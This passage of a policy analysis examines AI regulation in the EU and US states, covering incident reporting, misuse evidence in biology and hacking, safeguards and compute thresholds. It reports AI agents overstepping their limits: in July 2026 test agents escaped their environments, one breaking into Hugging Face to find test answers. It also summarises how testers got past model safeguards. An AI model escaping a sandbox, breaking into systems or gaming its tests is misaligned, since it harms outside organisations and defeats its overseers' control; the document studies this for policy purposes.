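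Outside testing has changed what companies do. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This is better evidence of changed practice than any published framework, but the companies volunteered for these tests. Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, will give auditors a legal right to access. However, auditors may still depend financially on developers if developers choose and pay them.

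### The break-ins of July 2026

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. The agent then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

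Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains that a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet by mistake. The models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

The attacks were an early test of the duty to report serious incidents, though they weren't misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack these organisations. The Indian Express reported on 31 July that both companies had told the European Commission before telling the public. The duty had applied for a year, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking it until 2 August. The companies may have been obeying the law, preparing for inspectors or trying to keep the trust of officials and customers.

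OpenAI also filed a formal report on the Hugging Face break-in, though commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), a compliance trainer, doubts that it did in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. A company that judges this for itself can report only the incidents that will become public anyway.

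The American state laws have a higher reporting threshold, requiring companies to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in July, so a company could have kept similar break-ins from state officials without clearly violating those laws.

### The Commission's first requests

Accounts differ on when the Commission first used its new powers, partly because it asked for information more than once. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits an interview published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right if the interview came out three days earlier.

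The August requests went to two groups, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to describe how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name these developers, but said the Commission had left out some providers it was already in close contact with. The second group, more than 30 companies, received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

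In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission has never published the list of recipients, so one of the two requests may date from August.

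On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet found a breach or fined anyone.

### Whether the Act covers tests

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think the July break-ins fall outside the Act because OpenAI and Anthropic had planned tests in closed environments, even though the agents ended up attacking real companies.

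A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, Punto Informatico reported. On this reading, a company does not learn that the Act covered its test until the test has gone wrong. The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company, though developers all over the world use it.

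The Commission has another argument, which does not depend on where the agent went. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. If OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, the failure came before the agent escaped. Bloomberg's sources describe the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the stronger argument, because a duty to assess the risks of development would mean little if it began only after development ended. But the argument is hard to reconcile with a broad exemption for testing, and the companies could ask the EU's courts to decide.

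The answer matters for misuse as well as accidents. A model under test may have no safeguards yet, so a thief or a disloyal employee could do more harm with it than with the released version. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission can do little about this risk.

### How much is due to the law

California's law, SB 53, is harder to judge from outside because incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027, so the public can't yet tell how many reports companies have filed. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law.

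xAI revised its framework on 30 June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published explanation, although the law requires large developers to justify such changes within 30 days. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have an answer. Officials could use public documents to check whether xAI complied, without access to a model.

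Other documents look like direct responses to the law. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and its clause on revisions follows the statute almost word for word. By July 2026 the framework's changelog described four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts it, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

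The copyright rules show that a legal duty may achieve little by itself. Euractiv reported that a year after the duty to summarise training data took effect, many companies had published only a sketchy summary or none. Companies could not be fined during that year. By contrast, twelve developers wrote safety frameworks when no law required them to. Companies' willingness to act therefore seems to have mattered more than legal obligation, at least until the Commission could enforce the rules.

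The two would be easier to separate if similar companies faced different rules. Researchers could, for example, compare developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue, the threshold at which the American state laws impose most of their duties. But very few companies train models large enough for these laws to cover, and the largest companies are subject to both the EU's rules and the state laws.

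The best evidence so far that enforcement adds to what companies do voluntarily is that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more than they had volunteered, and both replied. The Commission has not published their replies, which should show whether the companies changed their risk assessments after July.

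## Do the rules reduce misuse by criminals, terrorists and companies?

A developer can obey every safety rule without preventing a single crime. A rule on developers reduces misuse by their customers only if four conditions hold:

1. The model gives the attacker real uplift over a search engine, a textbook or an ordinary hacking tool.
2. The developer's safeguards block that help.
3. The rule led the developer to add those safeguards or to strengthen them.
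4. The attacker can't get equally good help elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model.

If each condition held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 24% (0.7^4). Since 2025, researchers have measured uplift, safeguards and open-weight models in some detail, but they haven't compared developers subject to a rule with similar developers that weren't, so their studies don't isolate the effect of a law.

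### Uplift in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a dual-use biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, and were given only safety training and the goal of each task. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

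Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. With so few successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, the difference could have been due to chance.

The AI group did get further. It led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

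AI helps much more when the work takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code for eight sets of biology tasks, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked people without expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

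| Task | With AI | Internet only | Effect of AI (range of uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 times as likely to succeed (0.24–2.62) |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74–2.62) |
| Eight sets of computer tasks | over 17% | about 5% | 4.16 times the odds (2.63–6.87) |
| Writing workable instructions | – | – | 4.7 times the odds (2.8–7.9) |

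Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the last two rows make the effects look slightly larger than they are. On the computer tasks, accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial's chat records and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. A more common explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing the work. If that is the main obstacle, a better chatbot won't help a novice much. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate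 for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than the apparent 21% (12 of 56).

The 29 may also have been the most able participants, in which case the others would have done worse even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift, but they didn't test this with new novices in the laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a separate article from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out the reanalysis with RAND. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

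Newer models also give better advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites research in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) similarly warns that the company's own model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious user "significant uplift". Both findings concern what the models can do, and a person would still have to carry out the work. They matter most for trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and may need help only with an unfamiliar field. The trial of novices can't measure how much AI adds for trained biologists.

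Some people have already tried to use AI for research that might help make biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* (FOX Business) reports that Anthropic described five such cases in September 2026 and banned the accounts. The company did not name the researchers or their institutions, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times). The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, so outsiders can't tell how many of the five cases were dangerous.

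### Hacking, extortion and rockets

In hacking there is evidence from real crimes as well as tests. By late 2025 the best models completed half of UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 9% two years earlier. That year the institute also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. Two models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then brought some of the largest jumps it had seen, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

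One of the tests is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best American models now complete 28.5 steps on average. But the simulated company has no staff trying to stop the attack, and the test's designers made sure that a way in exists.

Criminals using AI still break into companies that defend themselves. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others stole more than a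 terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment-card records.

Skilled gangs carried out thefts like these before they had AI. Anthropic judges that one person can now run campaigns that would have needed many specialists a year earlier, which is plausible given the speed of the attacks. But Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it has no comparison group of criminals without AI, so nobody can calculate from them how many extra attacks AI has caused.

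In the case closest to terrorism, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance code for a rocket. The New York Times writes that the context points to the Houthis, an armed movement that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Its members already had the hardware and knew how to build weapons, so Claude helped them by doing the work of software engineers.

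### How well safeguards hold

Besides training models to refuse, developers add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous questions and answers. A strong safeguard can also seriously hinder legitimate science. When a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate honest users. By August 2026 it had retrained the classifier and reduced these diversions by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

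UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but this now takes longer on the best-defended systems. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to get around the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later one's, where the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

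Progress elsewhere is less consistent. UK AISI found that simple, widely known attacks still work on some recent systems, and that most systems are easier to defeat on subjects other than biology. In 2026 its testers took six hours to find a method that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried with GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In February 2026 UK AISI also announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems. If criminals build similar tools, the time an expert needs to break a system's safeguards will be a less reliable measure of its safety.

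Anthropic's cases are similarly mixed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building spyware, but was less reliable when the user disguised the purpose. It blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests and missed others. For about three weeks, one of the extortionists used an access key stolen from a victim, and so paid nothing and had no account to ban. A rule requiring developers to check their customers' identities would have led investigators to the victim.

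Banning an account also doesn't undo what the user has already built. The Yemeni group had made simulation software that runs without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the ban didn't affect it.

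Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but the company released these models only during the period the investigation covers, and criminals may have found its older models good enough.

### Whether the rules led to the safeguards

UK AISI found that differences in capability account for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resist attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into them. This is encouraging for supporters of regulation, since a law can require companies to make that effort.

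So far, companies seem to have added their best-known safeguards by choice. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and called this a precaution. The EU's duties for such models began only that August, and California's in January 2026. Anthropic gave the danger of misuse as its reason for the biology blocks on Fable 5 and mentioned no law. The law may still have had some influence, because the AI Act was already in force when companies made these decisions and they may not disclose every motive.

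The rules also leave out much of the misuse on record. In Anthropic's hacking cases, AI often did most of the work, but people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. New York and Illinois exclude cyberattacks under meaningful human oversight from their definition of catastrophic risk, so the thefts probably fall outside it. Conventional weaponry such as the Yemeni rocket is listed neither in the states' definition nor among the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code must assess. Anthropic nevertheless added classifiers for explosives and weapons development, so its safeguards go further than the rules here.

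A law would probably have the most effect on developers that spend little on safeguards. UK AISI's results imply that some leading developers spend little on them, but the institute doesn't identify which. If it published results by company, researchers could see whether the developers with the weakest safeguards improved them after 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. They could also compare safeguards against biological weapons and hacking, which the Code names, with safeguards against kinds of misuse that it doesn't. Faster improvement on the named risks would suggest the Code had an effect, though companies were already paying more attention to biology before it existed.

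### Open-weight models as substitutes

Someone who can't get help from a closed model can download an open one. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The estimate is based on two models, China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the institute warns against applying it to other fields such as biology.

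These models are also cheap, and their safeguards barely slowed the testers. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Later that month the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the best closed models:

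| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws (of 41) exploited to run any code the attacker wants | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

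The comparison overstates how useful closed models are to criminals, because the institutes switched off the safeguards on the American ones to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the weaker open model may be more useful to a criminal who can't defeat them.

Safeguards on closed models might also limit what open models can do. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may help explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A model can't learn from answers that the other model refuses to give. If this explanation is right, a California rule that strengthens safeguards would also reduce misuse of models built in Beijing, at least until their developers can teach them the missing skills without distillation.

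An open-weight developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed the targeted abilities and left others intact. But fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further on their own data, may undo the protection. In its announcement, the institute didn't say how much skill or computing power this would take, and whether a terrorist could do it depends heavily on both.

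The American review of models before release doesn't deal with this problem. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models under the framework, which the White House does not plan to publish. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly rules out restricting open models that are already public. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. Officials have considered other measures, including making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. That might discourage legitimate businesses, but a criminal can run a downloaded model without a host.

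Safeguards on closed models mostly delay criminals' access to hacking capabilities, as compute controls would. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". A few months is long enough to fix many known software flaws, but hospitals and small firms often take longer to install the fixes.

In biology, defenders can also use the time to protect the materials an attacker would need. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* mentions that the United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The rules will need regular updates because AI agents beat the median human expert at evading the screening of DNA orders, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

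### Companies that misuse AI themselves

When a company sells a harmful product, a law can forbid the product, so the developer doesn't have to guess which customers are criminals. The EU's prohibited practices work this way.

*Risk without borders*, by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, checked the AI Act against nine kinds of malicious use. The paper found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression, and partial coverage of disinformation, abusive images, fraud and hacking. It found that the Act barely dealt with biological and chemical weapons, AI deliberately built to cause destruction, autonomous weapons, or the concentration of power. This is somewhat harsh on weapons, since the Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess chemical and biological threats. But the paper is right that the Act does almost nothing about a company that uses AI to dominate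 a market.

Elcano compared the Act's text with a list of risks, and didn't study what companies or police forces did after the bans began. That would be hard to study because employers rarely announce that they've dropped a plan to track workers' emotions, and those who never had such a plan comply without changing anything. Fines would identify only the companies caught breaking the rules.

The bans also have limited reach. The surveillance systems in Anthropic's investigation served governments outside the EU, such as those of Mali and Iran, and the Act doesn't bind their intelligence services. Inside the EU, the Act exempts national security. It could still stop a European company from selling a prohibited product to an ordinary police force or employer at home.

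Elcano pointed out one serious gap that the EU has since closed. The original Act only required labels on sexual images made without consent and AI-generated images of child abuse. Labels do little for the victim and are easy to get around. The ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones, took effect on 2 December 2026. As of 5 December, it is too early to know how much the ban has changed.

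There is reason to expect the ban to have some effect. These apps need customers to be able to find and pay for them, and app stores and payment companies may drop an app once it is plainly illegal. The ban can also cover general image generators, and the large companies that sell them have European revenue to lose. It is less likely to deter sellers who hide their identity or work from abroad.

Individuals can also run an open-weight image model at home. The Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, as Elcano notes, so the police would have to rely on criminal law. The rules have the same weakness against hacking, but here they can't even delay misuse, because today's open models are already good enough to produce such images. The ban can make them less convenient to produce, which may deter a schoolchild more than a determined abuser.

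Companies will probably also argue about which misuse they should have foreseen. Elcano notes that OpenAI blamed users' "misuse" of ChatGPT when defending itself in court over self-harm. The new ban holds developers of general-purpose products responsible only for foreseeable and reproducible results, so a developer could make a similar argument about a user who went to great lengths to obtain a forbidden image.

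Unlike most of the rules on frontier models, this ban could be tested fairly well. Researchers could count visits to nudification services from EU countries and from similar countries outside, before and after 2 December:

effect of the ban = (change in visits from the EU) − (change in visits from elsewhere)

The subtraction removes trends that affect both places, such as better image models or a scandal in the news. If a service closes worldwide because of the EU's ban, visits fall everywhere and the result understates the ban's effect. If Europeans disguise their location to keep using a service, the result overstates the effect. Reports from victims and schools would help correct for both errors and would measure the harm itself.

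## Does a compute threshold pick out the dangerous models?

Most duties on frontier developers in the EU and the American states apply once a model's training compute passes a fixed number of operations. Few of them cover dangerous models trained with less compute, and they make developers of harmless models above the threshold do work that protects nobody.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds even though they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Training a model with more compute usually reduces its errors in predicting text, and models that make fewer of these errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and rely on them more heavily. Each of these relationships has exceptions.

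Regulators still need some way to decide which models to examine more closely. Compute is easy to count, as Sastry and colleagues argue, and developers can estimate it before training starts because they plan large training runs in advance. With a given training method, less compute produces a weaker model. Because cost rises in proportion to compute, a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

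Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only to determine which models officials are told about and which ones developers must test. The test results would then determine the safeguards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, also recommends using the threshold to trigger further scrutiny and including a way to update it in the law. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to assess its systemic risks once it averages 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a large audience doesn't prove that the platform causes harm.

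This defence doesn't extend to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt work on any system above 10^25 operations whatever the tests showed.

### Small models that outperform large ones

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere repeated the argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

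Some of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much text. These comparisons therefore show that size is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence that compute is.

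Hooker's stronger evidence comes from improvements that add little or no training compute, such as letting a model reason step by step, search for information or use other software. Heim and Koessler accept an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for this with a safety margin of about a factor of ten. They doubt that such improvements would raise a model's performance by several generations.

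### Compute spent on each question

In September 2024, two months after Hooker's essay, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better when given more computing power to do so. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing this extra compute with training compute. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

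effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra compute per question

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, and a user then spends 10,000 times the usual compute on a question. That is four extra orders of magnitude, so the sum is:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model's training compute is below both the EU and the American thresholds, but it would perform roughly like a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, which is well above both.

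This is close to a worst case. Many methods stop helping after a certain amount of extra compute, though Ord expected developers to keep raising that limit. The extra reasoning helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so it probably matters more for hacking than for propaganda. And the user pays for it every time, which would discourage a petty criminal more than a foreign government.

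If the legal total included the compute used to run a model, the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests keeping the main threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Officials would then have to decide which models were trained this way.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected reasoning models to undermine the EU's rules in particular. Under those rules, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Caputo argues that the threshold works as a cut-off in practice, because the AI Office can't evaluate every general-purpose model. Caputo relied partly on reports from late 2024 that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Some researchers disputed these reports, and the largest runs were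 still growing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, released in February 2025, about 22 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

A compute threshold can miss capable small models even if the largest training runs keep growing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini's training probably took fewer than 10^25 operations. It estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for the original GPT-4, which is much weaker at both subjects. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covers GPT-4 but probably misses o3-mini.

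Compute also doesn't measure safeguards. Two models can be trained with the same amount of compute even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and UK AISI's tests suggest that such differences depend mostly on the developer's effort.

### Specialised biology models

A model that designs proteins can be useful to a weapon maker even if it lacks general abilities such as writing. Heim and Koessler report that such tools generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. Epoch AI found no publicly known biology model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

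President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biology models, 10^23 operations. By 2024, xTrimoPGLM had been trained with about six times that much compute, and many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Hooker saw no sign that these models were much riskier than their predecessors. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether any compute threshold makes sense in biology, because one low enough to matter would cover many developers.

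The EU's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models, so lowering the threshold wouldn't cover a tool that only designs proteins. Governments would have to regulate that tool under other laws, or control the materials needed to use its designs.

### How a fixed threshold ages

As training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. If the compute needed falls threefold every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 takes much less in 2026:

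10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A model with that capability has gone from ten times the EU threshold to well below it.

The threefold rate is an assumption, but older published figures imply something similar. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls about fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips: Heim and Koessler cite research in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or rises about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 4 by 1.4 leaves a roughly 2.9-fold annual gain from better methods. At that rate, training the model would take about 4 × 10^24 operations in 2026. The rate may now be higher, since AI does a growing share of AI research. The conclusion holds for any rate above about 2.2, which is enough to take the model below the EU threshold within three years.

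The threshold may not need to fall as quickly as the compute required for a given capability. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as the fastest the threshold might need to fall. By the time a capability takes little compute, companies may have repaired the software flaws it could exploit, and researchers may have found that it was never very dangerous. The most worrying new capabilities have also usually appeared first in the largest models, which remain far above the threshold.

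The same progress is also a reason to raise the threshold. Cheaper chips let smaller companies afford a run of 10^25 operations, and better methods let them get more out of it. To account for falling prices, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. That would have protected small firms, but as chips got cheaper, the law would have stopped covering some models even if they were just as dangerous.

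Training spread over many sites may also make a model's total compute harder to verify, as Hooker notes.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might not be. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the number today is higher. Only two of the numerical estimates exceed 10^26, those for Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

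Developers often don't publish the details needed to calculate compute, so Epoch AI infers many of its figures from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model near the 10^25 threshold is above or below it, and officials need the developer's records.

The number of models above these thresholds should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. If these forecasts are right, a rule written for a handful of models would apply to hundreds, many of them far behind the best models at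 the time.

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it has been slow to decide. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in the MLex news article *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would release that model from the presumption of systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported a revision.

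In October 2025 the European Commission's research centre published six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. An internal note then listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Waiting gives companies a stable rule but leaves the AI Office with more models to supervise.

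### Tests, company size and official lists

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. A test for help with pathogens could identify a dangerous model even if it was trained with little compute. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if the law applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Tests therefore work better as a requirement for developers the law already covers than as a way to decide which developers it covers.

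Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The law would cover everything such a company does with AI, including small models like o3-mini and systems that combine dozens of them. It could also deal with dangers that no single model creates, such as poor protection of a secret training method or the quiet removal of an internal check on executives. This makes it better suited than a compute threshold to preventing a coup by a company's leaders.

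A company's spending also changes more slowly than its technology, so lawmakers would need to update a spending threshold less often. However, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold without counting as a large developer under the American state laws, which require revenues above $500 million. Neither test would cover a small laboratory that builds something dangerous cheaply.

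The AI Act also allows the Commission to classify a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, using criteria such as its size, its training data and its number of users. Under Article 52, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months. This could cover a capable model trained with little compute, provided that officials know about it. If the model's weights are public, thousands of people may have copied it before the Commission acts. The broad criteria also give officials some of the discretion that critics of government review fear.

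Hooker proposes a threshold that covers a fixed top percentage of each year's models, together with an index of several risk measures. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But under a purely relative ranking, a model that was dangerous last year could drop out because newer models were larger, even though it was no safer.

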